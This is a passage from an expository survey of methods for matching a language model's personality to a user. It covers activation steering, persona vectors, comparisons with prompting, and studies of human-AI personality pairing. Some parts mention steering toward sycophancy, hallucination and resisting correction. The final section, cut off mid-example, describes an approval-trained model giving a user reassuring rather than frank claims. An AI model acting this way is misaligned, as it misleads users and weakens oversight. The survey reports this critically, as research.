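Zhu and colleagues match a model to a person by shifting the model's activations instead of changing its prompt or weights. They fit their method, Personality Activation Search (PAS), separately to each person.

### How PAS works

A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this list and adds to it. Some of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. PAS selects a few of these heads and shifts their output.

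The procedure starts from the person's known questionnaire answers. Zhu and colleagues write two versions of each item that quote the statement, ask whether the model agrees, and end in either "Yes" or "No". They run both through the model and record what every head computes. For the anxious employee, "Worry about things" with "Yes" would be an example of how this person answers, and with "No" it would be a counterexample. The published equations don't show exactly how a person's answers determine which version is the example, but the answers must determine this at some step, or everyone would get the same shift. The yes-or-no format also drops the difference between "very accurate" and "moderately accurate".

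The researchers then train a probe for each head on 60% of these texts. Like the probes that detect a user's age or education, each probe turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x})$. The vector $x$ is the head's activations, $\theta$ is the probe's weights, and $p$ is the estimated probability that a text is an example rather than a counterexample. They test every probe on the other 40% of the texts and keep the $K$ heads whose probes are most accurate.

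The weights $\theta$ also define a direction in the head's activations, along which examples and counterexamples are easiest to tell apart. For each selected head $h$ in layer $l$, PAS adds a vector $v_l^h$ that points in this direction:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\left(\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha v_l^h\right)$$

Here, $x_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$. The matrix $P_l^h$ converts it into the head's smaller set of numbers, $\mathrm{Att}_l^h$ is the head's normal computation, and $Q_l^h$ converts the result back. For heads that PAS didn't select, $v_l^h$ is zero. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift and is the same for all selected heads.

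Suppose a head produces only two numbers instead of its real 128. Its output for some token is $(0.5, -1.0)$, and the probe's direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Multiplying the pairs and adding gives $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$, so the probe's estimated probability of a match is 38%. With $\alpha = 2$, the output becomes $(0.5 + 1.2, -1.0 + 1.6) = (1.7, 0.6)$. The sum rises by 2, to 1.5, and the probability rises to 82%. With $\alpha = 10$, the probability is almost 100%, but the added vector is about nine times as long as the original output and overwhelms whatever else the head was computing.

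PAS therefore searches between 0 and 10 for the $\alpha$ with the best Aligned Score (the average distance between the model's and the person's answers, where lower is better). The search relies on the score having a single low point. If $\alpha = 3.3$ gives 1.05 and $\alpha = 6.7$ gives 1.30, the low point can't be above 6.7, so the search drops that part of the range and tries new values in the rest. If each round removes a third of the range, twelve rounds narrow it to a width of less than 0.1.

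Zhu and colleagues say the result takes only about 1,000 numbers per person to store, though 24 heads with 128 numbers each would come to about 3,000. Fitting takes roughly a fifth as long as individual training with DPO.

### How well PAS matches people

The table adds up the Aligned Scores for each group of traits.

| Model | Method | Big Five | Dark Triad | All eight traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
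| Llama-3-8B | PAS | 4.41 | 4.48 | 8.89 |
| | Personalized Soups | 4.98 | 4.68 | 9.66 |
| | Pasted answers | 5.96 | 5.19 | 11.15 |
| | Individual DPO | 7.45 | 5.52 | 12.97 |
| Llama-3-70B | PAS | 4.74 | 4.47 | 9.21 |
| | Pasted answers | 5.21 | 4.73 | 9.94 |
| | Personalized Soups | 5.21 | 4.83 | 10.04 |
| | Individual DPO | 7.21 | 5.09 | 12.30 |
| GPT-4o | Pasted answers | 4.42 | 2.39 | 6.81 |

PAS has the best total on both Llama models, but its lead over pasting answers into the prompt shrinks from 2.26 on the smaller model to 0.73 on the larger one. Pasting answers works better on the larger model, while PAS does slightly worse. The improvement in prompting doesn't fit Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that larger models are harder to adapt to one person because their training aims at general abilities.

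#### The comparison with GPT-4o

Zhu and colleagues write that PAS makes Llama-3-8B outperform GPT-4o. On the Big Five, however, the two are nearly tied, with totals of 4.41 for PAS and 4.42 for GPT-4o (lower is better), and GPT-4o is ahead on three of the five traits. The result also depends on the number of heads. PAS totalled 4.53 with 6 heads, 4.47 with 12, 4.41 with 24 and 4.82 with 48. The main results match the 24-head version, so the researchers seem to have chosen the setting that did best on the same test. With 12 heads, PAS would have scored worse than GPT-4o.

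GPT-4o is clearly ahead overall across the eight traits, mostly because of the scores for narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4o scored 0.76 and 0.83 on these, while PAS scored 1.85 and 1.67. Both PAS scores are worse than the 1.6 that random answers would get for a person who uses the whole scale evenly.

GPT-4o's results exclude the roughly 20% of queries it refused. If the refusals were spread evenly over the traits, its average distance on the refused questions would have to be about 2.15 for its overall result to be as poor as that of PAS. That is much worse than guessing, so the exclusion probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's lead across eight traits. But it could easily have determined which of the two came out ahead on the Big Five, where they nearly tied.

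#### The comparison with training

The DPO baseline is a weak comparison because its training data excluded a person's neutral answers. If someone chooses the middle option for 30% of the items and the trained model never does, those items add at least 0.3 to the score on an average trait, compared with a gap of about 0.6 per trait between DPO and PAS on the Big Five.

Ordinary fine-tuning is a fairer comparison. On Llama-3-8B, PAS still had the best (lowest) Big Five total. Updating all the weights gave 4.89, and three forms of tuning that take less compute gave 4.94 to 5.15. But PAS had the worst neuroticism score of the five methods, and neuroticism is probably the trait that matters most for the anxious employee. PAS scored 0.98, while the best of those three forms scored 0.85.

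#### Written responses

PAS also did better than pasted answers when the model had to write about a situation instead of choosing an option, though the margin depended on the judge. On Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o rated the PAS text better in 31% of cases, the pasted-answers text better in 27%, and the rest as ties. The three human raters preferred PAS in 41% of cases and pasted answers in 21%. Human judgment is arguably the better guide, but three raters is a very small sample.

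### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, obtains a steering vector more simply, without training a probe. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used its procedure for both ends of each Big Five trait. For nervousness, a strong language model writes five pairs of instructions, one of each pair asking for nervous behaviour and the other for its absence. It also writes 40 questions on which the difference should show, and a guide for scoring the answers. The model to be steered answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction. The vector is the average difference between its activations in the two cases:

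$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{h}(x_i, y_i^{+}) - \bar{h}(x_i, y_i^{-})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the responses with and without the trait, and $\bar{h}$ is the average of the residual stream over all tokens in a response. Both responses are about the same subject, so subtracting one average from the other mostly cancels out the subject and leaves the trait. The developer then adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at one layer while the model writes, and tests whether this works on the other half of the questions.

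Steering works better for some traits than for others. Feng and colleagues found that nervousness rose from 13 out of 100 without steering to 46 at $\alpha = 1$ and 97 at $\alpha = 2$, while self-interest rose only from 8 to 13 and 21. They attribute the small rise in self-interest to safety training, which would also make it hard to match a selfish user. Dependability was already at 94 without steering and hardly changed.

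#### The texts behind a vector

The texts researchers use to build a vector can matter more than the formula. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) compared six kinds of vector in 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Five came from activations recorded while the model answered "Yes" or "No" to statements about itself, much as in PAS. The sixth came from activations recorded while the model made the statements itself, such as "I like to see the best in others." When the steered models described what they would do in a situation, the sixth kind had the strongest effect in 89.5% of cases (counting ties as wins for each), while none of the others exceeded 2.1%.

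One of the five losing vectors was also a difference of averages, so the formula can't explain the result. Blas and colleagues found that probes could separate the yes-or-no activations perfectly in every case, and think this is because the activations mainly encode "yes" and "no". A vector built from them may help a model choose the right answer without changing much of what it writes. On the multiple-choice questionnaire, the five losing vectors did much better, with 19% to 29% of wins against 47% for the sixth. PAS could have the same weakness, although it shifts attention heads instead of the whole residual stream and fits a person instead of a trait.

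### Neuron-based control

A more selective approach changes the activity of individual neurons, the units in each layer that become more or less active depending on the text. Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons linked to a personality trait and changed their activity to make the model express that trait. They also built PersonalityBench, which has about 90 questions on everyday situations for each Big Five trait.

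Feng and colleagues used PersonalityBench to compare several methods on Llama-3-8B. With each method, they pushed a trait as high and then as low as possible. The two results add up to a score with a maximum of 10, and a model that didn't respond to steering would score about 6.

| Method | Neuroticism | Openness | Average of five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.42 | 9.66 | 9.61 |
| Persona vectors | 9.79 | 9.81 | 9.60 |
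| Neuron-based control | 9.92 | 8.50 | 9.43 |
| Character description in the prompt | 9.54 | 9.21 | 9.43 |
| One adjective in the prompt | 7.18 | 6.31 | 8.39 |
| ActAdd, an older steering vector | 8.90 | 8.52 | 8.20 |
| PAS | 6.98 | 6.93 | 6.93 |

Persona vectors score higher overall than neuron-based control only because of their results on openness. On the other four traits, neuron-based control averages 9.67 and persona vectors 9.55. Feng and colleagues suggest that a small set of neurons doesn't fully cover the many sides of openness, such as curiosity and a taste for art.

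PAS came last on PersonalityBench, far behind a short description in the prompt. Its good results on PAPI are consistent with this, because PersonalityBench gives full marks for the most extreme behaviour, while PAPI penalises a model that is more extreme than the person. PAS also chooses the size of its shift to fit questionnaire answers. But because it can barely move a trait in written answers, it isn't much use to someone whose traits are far from the model's own.

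### Why traits interfere

Matching a person means adjusting several traits at once, and the vectors for those traits usually aren't independent. Shifting the model along one vector can also shift it along another, by an amount that depends on the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the vectors for extraversion and openness both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. A developer who adds one unit of extraversion also moves the model half a unit toward openness. If the developer adds $a$ units of the extraversion vector and $b$ units of the openness vector, the model moves

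$$a + 0.5b \ \text{ toward extraversion} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5a + b \ \text{ toward openness.}$$

To raise extraversion by one unit and leave openness alone, the developer has to solve $a + 0.5b = 1$ and $0.5a + b = 0$. The solution is $a = 4/3$ and $b = -2/3$, so they must subtract some openness to compensate. The combined shift has length

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the cosine. This is 1.15 for a cosine of 0.5 but 2.29 for a cosine of 0.9. Separating two closely related traits therefore takes a much larger shift, and large shifts are more likely to damage the text.

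Some spillover would be realistic, because traits are related in people too. Conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to occur together, as do extraversion and openness. Blas and colleagues checked whether steering reproduces these patterns in 13 of their models. Ten showed the expected link between agreeableness and conscientiousness, but only one showed the link between neuroticism and low conscientiousness, and none showed all the expected relations. Raising the neuroticism of the employee's assistant may therefore change its other traits in ways that would be unusual for an anxious person.

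The same experiment measured how consistently the other traits changed as the steering got stronger. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. These figures don't show how large the side effects were, since a trait can change consistently but only slightly.

### Steering several traits at once

The arithmetic above solves only the part of the problem caused by overlapping directions. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) point to another cause in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. They steer each trait at a different layer. Adding a shift for extraversion at an early layer changes the activations at all later layers, so they differ from the ones the researchers used to train the other vectors. A vector that pointed toward neuroticism in the normal model may no longer do so after the shift.

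Sequential Adaptive Steering trains the vectors one after another. It trains the extraversion vector on the normal model's activations. For the next trait, neuroticism, it uses a mixture of normal activations and activations already shifted toward or away from extraversion by random amounts. The new probe has to separate high from low neuroticism whatever the level of extraversion, so it learns to ignore the direction that extraversion uses.

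They choose the layer for each trait with the Fisher ratio:

$$\frac{(\mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}})^2}{\sigma_{\text{high}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{low}}^2}$$

This ratio compares the distance between the average activations for high and low levels of a trait, measured along a single direction, with the spread of activations around those averages. A high ratio means the two groups barely overlap.

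They tested the method on Llama-3-8B by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness at the same time. GPT-4 rated the model's written answers to questionnaire items on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version of the model | Extraversion (aim: up) | Neuroticism (aim: up) | Agreeableness (aim: down) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
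| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and a sharp rise usually means the text is becoming incoherent. Separately trained vectors nearly tripled perplexity but barely changed the personality. Training the vectors in sequence gave much better control but raised perplexity by 46%, close to the 50% limit that Hoppe and colleagues set for usable text. The answers were at most 20 tokens long, and a model that stays coherent for one sentence might not stay coherent for a page.

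Simply adding trait vectors together sometimes works. Feng and colleagues add all their vectors at a single layer, so no vector is applied to activations that another has already shifted at an earlier layer. When they added the vectors for being outgoing and compassionate, scores for extraversion and agreeableness both rose. When they subtracted the compassionate vector instead, extraversion stayed high and agreeableness fell. These tests combined only two vectors at a time.

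The same team also varied the mixture of traits during a conversation. Before each reply, the model picks a strength from −2 to +2 for each trait based on the situation, and the system ignores values from −0.5 to +0.5. In one scenario, a food truck owner receives a friendly invitation while he is overwhelmed with work. The unsteered model thanks the sender politely, while the steered one sounds short of time and close to giving up. Across 800 such scenarios, judges preferred the steered replies in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. This could help match real people, whose behaviour also varies. For example, an anxious employee may be calm with clients, which an assistant with one fixed level of neuroticism can't reproduce.

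#### Choosing the layer during writing

The best layer for a trait may also change from one token to the next. In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) observed this in Llama-3.1-8B and designed a method that chooses the layers as the model writes. At every token, the method compares each layer's recent activations with each trait's vector. It then assigns every trait its own layer, preferring layers whose activations have moved toward that trait more than toward the others.

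Control was measured as a slope, the number of points a judge's rating rises when steering strength increases by 1. For power-seeking in Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors built from average differences, SYNC had a slope of 0.37, compared with 0.22 for fixed separate layers and 0.03 for blending all the vectors into one. Across two models, two ways of building vectors and seven traits, SYNC had the highest slope in 21 of 28 cases, and 15 of these leads were statistically significant.

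SYNC did not lead on sycophancy in any of the four tests, and in one the slope was slightly negative, so increasing the strength did not help. The seven traits were undesirable behaviours from AI safety research, such as hallucinating and resisting correction. None belonged to the Big Five, so it is unclear whether SYNC would help with ordinary personality traits.

### Steering compared with prompting

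Until recently, most evidence favoured prompting. Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) found that a character description in the prompt changed Big Five traits more than steering vectors did. Blas and colleagues, two of whom worked on that study, now report the opposite. They think earlier researchers often stopped searching for the best steering strength too soon. Activations are much larger in some layers and models than in others, so a strength that is large for one may be negligible for another, and the best value can be thousands of units away.

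To fix this, they measure strength in units based on the model's own activations. For each layer, they average the activations for 500 statements that express a trait and, separately, for 500 that express its opposite. One unit is half the distance between the two averages. They then increase the strength one unit at a time until the text stops being fluent.

With this search, steering beat character descriptions in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. The scale again runs to 10, and a model that doesn't respond scores 6, so these percentages understate the difference. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the score rose from 7.3 with a prompt to 8.5 with steering, a gain of 16.4% that almost doubles the distance from 6. Prompting remained ahead in two of the larger Gemma models. In the 27-billion-parameter version, it scored 9.0 and steering scored 7.5.

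The comparison probably favours steering somewhat. Blas and colleagues tried steering at many layers and strengths, and apparently chose among these settings using the same situations as in the final comparison, although with a different judge. They did not tune the character descriptions in this way. They also limited the answers to 64 tokens.

#### Imitating a prompt

A steering vector normally adds the same shift to the activations at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) examined whether prompts do this too. They took a response that a model had written under an instruction, ran it through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

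They then trained a steering method to copy this pattern:

$$h' = h + \alpha \max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

Here $h$ is the activations for a token, $z$ is the steering vector, and $w$ and $b$ are learned values that determine how much of $z$ to add. Suppose $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.5 at the first token of praise in a flattering reply and −0.8 at a comma. With $\alpha = 1$, the method adds $1.5z$ to the activations for the praise token and nothing to those for the comma.

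One study compared methods by how strongly they made a model show three traits (being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate) while keeping its text as coherent as it was with prompting. In three small models, a difference-of-averages vector applied at one layer scored between 29 and 35 out of 100. The new method, applied at all layers, scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. Much of the improvement over the single-layer vector came from steering at every layer, since a constant shift trained in the same way and applied at all layers scored between 84 and 96.

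Results were mixed when the instruction was about the format of an answer, such as how many sections to write. Gemma 2 9B followed 72% of these instructions with the best steering method and 86% with a prompt. A method that learns from prompted responses may also copy their faults. If a prompt for high neuroticism produces a caricature, a vector trained to imitate those responses will produce one too.

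Both teams got some of their best results by combining prompting with steering. Blas and colleagues found that a character description and steering together beat either alone in 13 of 14 models. Heyman and Vandeputte added steering to the prompt in Gemma 2 9B, which raised the share of format instructions it followed from 86% to 93%. The combination makes sense for matching a person because a prompt can include particular facts, such as that the person is calm with clients, and a vector can set how strongly a trait comes through.

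### From one trait to one person

Steering requires access to a model's internal computations. Anyone can have this access with an open model such as Llama. OpenAI could steer its own models, but people and companies that use GPT-4o through its interface can't change the model's activations. Outside the provider, people who work with closed models can only use prompting and whatever training the provider offers.

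Steering a model too far degrades its text. Hoppe and colleagues note that the more traits a developer steers at once, the less each one can move before this happens. This makes it harder to match unusual people, who need large shifts on several traits. Models also differ in how much they respond to steering. Gemma 3 1B hardly responded at all in experiments by Blas and colleagues, who don't know why.

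The main experiments with the newer methods push traits as far as they will go or check that a combination moves in the intended direction. Matching a person usually requires stopping partway. That should be possible, because Blas and colleagues found that a trait usually rises almost in a straight line as the strength increases. If an unsteered model scores 2.0 on neuroticism and reaches 4.8 at a strength of 7, a developer can estimate the right strength for the employee's score of 4.0:

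$$\alpha = 7 \times \frac{4.0 - 2.0}{4.8 - 2.0} = 5$$

The developer would then have to correct for the effect on the other four traits.

Matching a person's scores perfectly on all five traits would still miss a lot about them, because two people with the same scores but different answers would get the same vectors. PAS uses answers to individual items and could in principle distinguish these people, but it had very little effect on the traits expressed in written answers. Researchers could try to combine the strengths of both approaches by turning one person's 120 answers into first-person statements, building a vector from the difference between those statements and their opposites, and testing it on new items and free writing.

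Such a vector would still change the assistant's own character. Steering toward neuroticism makes the assistant sound anxious, as a prompt beginning with "You are" does, and a vector has no simple equivalent of "The user is". The closest thing is a dashboard control, built by Chen and colleagues in 2024, that shifts the model's estimate of who it is talking to. A version for neuroticism might let an assistant take the employee's anxiety into account without sounding anxious itself.

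## Whether users benefit from a matched model

Prompting, training and steering can all bring a model's answers closer to a person's, but a closer match is only useful if it benefits that person. To find out whether it does, researchers have studied how much people like the answers, how well they work with the assistant, and whether its advice serves their long-term goals.

### The case for matching

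Supporters of matching argue that people differ, so a model built to one standard will suit some of them badly. Zhu and colleagues expect users to be more satisfied with a model that understands how they communicate and what they care about, and to trust it more. Kelley and Riedl, who are more cautious about personalisation, also cite evidence that a model can use what it knows about a user to answer at the right level and help them produce better work. A user who gets the right amount of detail the first time doesn't have to ask again or skim past what they already know.

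Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, make a related argument about productivity. Earlier experiments found that AI tools raise workers' productivity on average, by 14% in one study of customer support, but the gains vary with skill, seniority and gender. Those experiments gave everyone the same tool. If part of the variation comes from a poor fit between tool and worker, fitting the tool to the worker should raise the average gain and narrow the differences. But personality may explain little of this variation, since novices may gain more than experts because they have more to learn.

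Ju and Aral also cite evidence that creative work becomes more alike when everyone uses an AI with the same prompt, and that giving the AI varied personas prevents this. That is a good argument for varying personas, but a developer could get the same variety by assigning them at random.

Differences between users justify matching a model's personality to each of them only when the personality that suits some users best is worse for others. If a calmer assistant is much better for nervous users and slightly better for everyone else, the developer should make it calmer for everyone.

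### The 300-prompt test

Zhu and colleagues say that an assistant aligned with its user's values is "certainly" a good assistant. They tested this on 300 general prompts. Each evaluator filled in the 120-item questionnaire, and the researchers used PAS, their activation-based method, to fit Llama-3-70B to the answers. They also built an opposite assistant for each evaluator by inverting the answers, so that a 5 became a 1. The evaluators compared each assistant's responses with the unmodified model's, without knowing which was which.

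| Assistant | Won against unmodified model | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the evaluator | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Built from inverted answers | 29% | 33% | 38% |

Excluding ties, the matched assistant won 55% of its comparisons. If there were 300 comparisons including ties, it won 114 and lost 93, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. If every evaluator judged every prompt, there were 900 comparisons, and the probability of a split at least that uneven falls to about 1%.

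More comparisons don't make up for having so few evaluators. The appendix describes three, although one sentence mentions five. They were two computer science students and a university counsellor with a doctorate in psychology, all aged 25 to 35. Even if all three preferred their matched assistant overall, that would happen by chance one time in eight if each were equally likely to prefer either assistant. The test gives some reason to think that these three people slightly preferred their matched assistants, but three people are too few to tell how common that preference is among users.

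The gap between the matched and inverted assistants is larger. The matched one's win rate was 7 percentage points above its loss rate, and the inverted one's was 9 points below. But inverting someone's answers may produce an assistant that nobody would want. If the evaluators were diligent and curious, as people with advanced degrees often are, their inverted assistants were careless and incurious. That could make the assistants worse for any user, since Llama-3-8B did slightly worse on all eight of Zhu and colleagues' reasoning tests when they lowered its conscientiousness than when they raised it.

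An assistant fitted to one of the other evaluators would have been a better control. If the counsellor liked the assistant fitted to a student as much as their own, the benefit would come from traits that most people like in an assistant, and a developer could give those traits to everyone's assistant.

The instructions may also have favoured the matched assistant. On the form, evaluators chose which answer better satisfied their needs, but according to the appendix, they also judged how well each response fitted their personal values. An assistant built to reflect those values could win on that criterion without being any more useful.

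### Pairing people with AI personalities

Ju and Aral studied how well people's personalities fit with an AI's in paid work. In October 2024, 1,258 people in the United States each spent 40 minutes making online advertisements for a real think tank's annual report with a GPT-4o agent. They first completed a Big Five questionnaire with only ten items, two for each trait. The agent could chat, rewrite the text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad. Ju and Aral prompted the agent to be either high or low on each trait, chosen at random, which gave 32 possible personalities. The participants learned only afterwards that their partner was an AI.

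They produced 7,266 ads. Another 1,168 people rated samples of these from 1 to 7 on text quality, image appeal and how likely they were to click.

The analysis estimates how the effect of an agent's trait depends on the person. When the agent's trait $a$ changes from low to high, the predicted change in the outcome is

$$\Delta_a = \beta_a + \sum_h \beta_{ha} T_h$$

Here $T_h$ is the person's score on trait $h$, rescaled from 0 to 1. The number $\beta_a$ is the part of the effect that is the same for everyone, and $\beta_{ha}$ is how much the effect changes between people with the lowest and highest scores on trait $h$. Five human traits and five agent traits give 25 of these pairing terms.

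A statistically significant pairing term doesn't establish that matching beats the best single assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers and looking only at extraversion, that a conscientious agent has $\beta_a = 0.1$ and a pairing term of $\beta_{ha} = -0.4$. It raises quality by 0.1 for the least extraverted people, has no effect at a score of 0.25, and lowers quality by 0.3 for the most extraverted. The developer should then give it only to people below 0.25. If $\beta_a$ were −0.1 instead, the pairing term would be just as large, but the conscientious agent would be worse for everyone, so there would be no reason to personalise this trait.

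The table lists the pairings singled out by Ju and Aral and in their university's announcement, MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026).

| Person high in | Agent prompted to be high in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Lower overall ad quality |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Lower overall ad quality |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Lower overall ad quality |
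| Extraversion | Extraversion | Better text |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | Better text |
| Openness | Conscientiousness | Better text |

The first pairing had the largest effect on overall quality, at about 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 and 0.26 for the other two harmful pairings. If these figures are the pairing terms in the formula, they compare people at opposite ends of a trait. For two people half the scale apart, the largest effect would be about 0.2.

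#### From ratings to clicks

To see whether the ratings mattered in practice, Ju and Aral ran 1,152 of the ads on the social network X. Ads whose text was rated one standard deviation better had a click-through rate 7.0% higher. They multiply this by the largest pairing effect:

$$0.39 \times 7.0\% \approx 2.7\%$$

An ad that would have received 1,000 clicks would therefore receive about 1,027. That increase could be useful in a large campaign, but it is calculated from two separate estimates, not measured by comparing clicks between well and badly paired teams. The calculation also assumes that pairing changes text quality as much as the combined quality score, which includes the image and the raters' own likelihood of clicking.

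#### How reliable the pairings are

The 2025 preprint prominently reported that a neurotic agent improved teamwork for agreeable people and harmed it for conscientious people, based on a survey after the task. But with 25 pairing terms for each outcome, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none of the effects were real. The later version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, corrects for the number of tests, and none of the teamwork effects remains statistically significant.

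The agents also showed their assigned personalities only faintly. Ju and Aral checked the agents' messages for signs of each trait, such as exclamation marks for extraversion and asking permission for agreeableness. Agents told to be high in a trait differed from those told to be low in it by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves, an agent told to be extraverted would seem more extraverted than one told to be introverted only about 54% of the time ($\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution).

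Such prompts affect questionnaire answers much more strongly, as Kao and Volkova found with the similar GPT-4o mini. The prompts changed ad quality by as much as 0.39 standard deviations, which is surprising given how little the messages changed. Perhaps the prompts affected the agent's editing more than its chat, or perhaps chance inflated the largest estimates.

Ju and Aral randomly assigned traits to the agents but couldn't do the same for people, so the results for extraverts could reflect something that tends to accompany extraversion, such as age or experience in sales. The results for these pairings also come from one task and one 2024 model, and they expect the exact effects to differ in other models. Ju and Aral co-founded Pairium, a company that offers AI personalisation services, which gives them a commercial interest in the general finding.

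Independent replications would therefore be especially valuable. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), an earlier paper by Ju and Aral, describes the same procedure and appears to use the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication. In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Jha and Jasim describe an experiment on whether personality fit reduces mental effort and improves creative work, but their summary gives only the results they expect.

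### Whether similar is better

Persona-matching is based on the assumption that people do best with an assistant like themselves. Psychologists have good evidence for a narrower claim, that people tend to like others who resemble them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) describes some early evidence that this extends to machines. Nass and Lee found that users preferred a computer personality like their own. In an experiment by Ruijten, dominant people gave higher ratings to a dominant restaurant-ranking system, and submissive people preferred a submissive one.

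Eder and colleagues tested the idea by having 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They prompted the model to be extraverted or introverted and to argue a particular side. Participants preferred a model that shared their opinion, but sharing their level of extraversion made little or no difference. Introverts even rated the introverted model as less trustworthy and competent than the extraverted one, the opposite of what similarity should produce.

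The researchers' prompt for the introverted model may explain part of this. It included features of introverts' language, such as fewer words about social life. Someone who dislikes carrying a conversation may prefer a partner who will do it for them, and a model that copies their reserve would do less of that.

Research on human teams describes an alternative to similarity called complementary fit, in which partners do well because each supplies what the other lacks. Only five of Ju and Aral's 25 pairings test the two ideas directly, because only those involve the same trait on both sides. In these five, a positive pairing term is evidence for similarity and a negative one is evidence for complementarity. The term was positive for extraversion and conscientiousness, at least for text quality.

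In the other 20 pairings, neither theory makes a clear prediction because, for example, an extravert working with a conscientious agent may or may not be conscientious too. These 20 include all three pairings that lowered overall quality and one that improved the text, an open person with a conscientious agent. Ju and Aral conclude that similarity and difference are both too coarse to explain which pairings work. They also acknowledge that they couldn't fully predict the pairings' effects, so a developer would have to test each pairing for each kind of task.

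This complicates persona-matching, which copies all of a person's traits at once. Suppose the anxious employee is also conscientious. A matched agent would be conscientious too. Its conscientiousness should improve the text they write together, because the employee is conscientious, but lower the overall quality of their ads, because the employee is anxious. Whether the employee benefits overall depends on the size of these effects and on how the agent's copied anxiety affects the work.

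### Liking, performance and long-term goals

The assistant a person likes best may not be the one that most improves their work. In the preprint version of Ju and Aral's paper, people high in openness produced better ad text with a conscientious agent but rated the teamwork lower on four of six measures, including mutual support. The teamwork effects may be due to chance, but if they are real, a company that chose agents by user satisfaction would take a useful one away from these people.

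A pairing can also improve one measure of performance while worsening another. According to MIT Sloan's *What is personality pairing?*, extraverts were more productive with a conscientious agent. Ju and Aral measured productivity by the number of ads, and the same pairing reduced ad quality the most. It might suit an agency that needs 50 rough drafts by noon, but a client paying for one good ad should avoid it.

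Even a good response doesn't always serve the person's long-term goals. Kelley and Riedl built GoalPref-Bench to test this problem, using 250 scenarios in areas such as health and finance where a person's long-term goal conflicts with what they want now. In one, the person prefers extreme workouts, but avoiding injury requires increasing the load gradually. This user would probably rate an extreme plan highly on the first day, but it might leave them too injured to train by the second month.

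GPT-4o wrote the full scenarios from short outlines. Each includes:

- the situation and some background;
- the person's goal and the preference that conflicts with it;
- a goal for the assistant, which agrees with the person's long-term goal;
- reasons to promote the goal, and reasons to give in to the preference.

Kelley and Riedl use the scenarios to compare a model's advice with and without a user profile. A second model judges which advice better serves the goal. In a longer version, a model playing the user argues against the advice for ten rounds. This tests whether the assistant keeps working toward the goal when the user pushes for something else, behavior that would tend to lower a satisfaction rating.

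The benchmark is easier than real life because each scenario specifies which of the person's wishes is the genuine long-term one. A real user might never mention an injury, or might care more about one hard race this summer than about their knees in ten years. An assistant that always assumes the cautious goal is the real one would override that user's choice.

Advice that fits people's preferences can also help them reach their goals. Suppose a gradual programme adds 2 kilograms a week to what someone can lift, but they find it so dull that they quit after three weeks and gain only 6. A programme with one hard challenge a week might add only 1.5 kilograms a week, but if they continue for twelve weeks, they gain 18. An assistant fitted to this person's tendency to get bored could recommend the second programme from the start. This is probably the best argument for using personality in advice,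 and it doesn't require the assistant to resemble the user.

GoalPref-Bench scores only the advice, so it can't show whether anyone follows it or benefits from it. To find out, researchers would have to ask people for their goals at the start, randomly assign them a matched or an ordinary assistant, and check their progress months later. Ju and Aral's participants worked with their agent for only 40 minutes, and those in the experiment by Eder and colleagues talked to theirs for at most five.

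## What else changes in the answers when a model knows its user

A user profile can change an answer's claims as well as its tone, even when the developer wants only the tone to adapt. Kelley and Riedl trace this to training, which rewarded the model for responses that people approve of. A profile then helps the model predict what that user will approve of.

Suppose the anxious employee asks whether the new company is financially sound, and its finances are in fact shaky. The model can give a frank answer or a reassuring one. Among users who like directness, 90% would approve of the frank answer and 50% of the reassuring one. Among users who want comfort, the figures are 40% and 80%. If 60% of all users like directness, a model without a profile can expect these approval rates:

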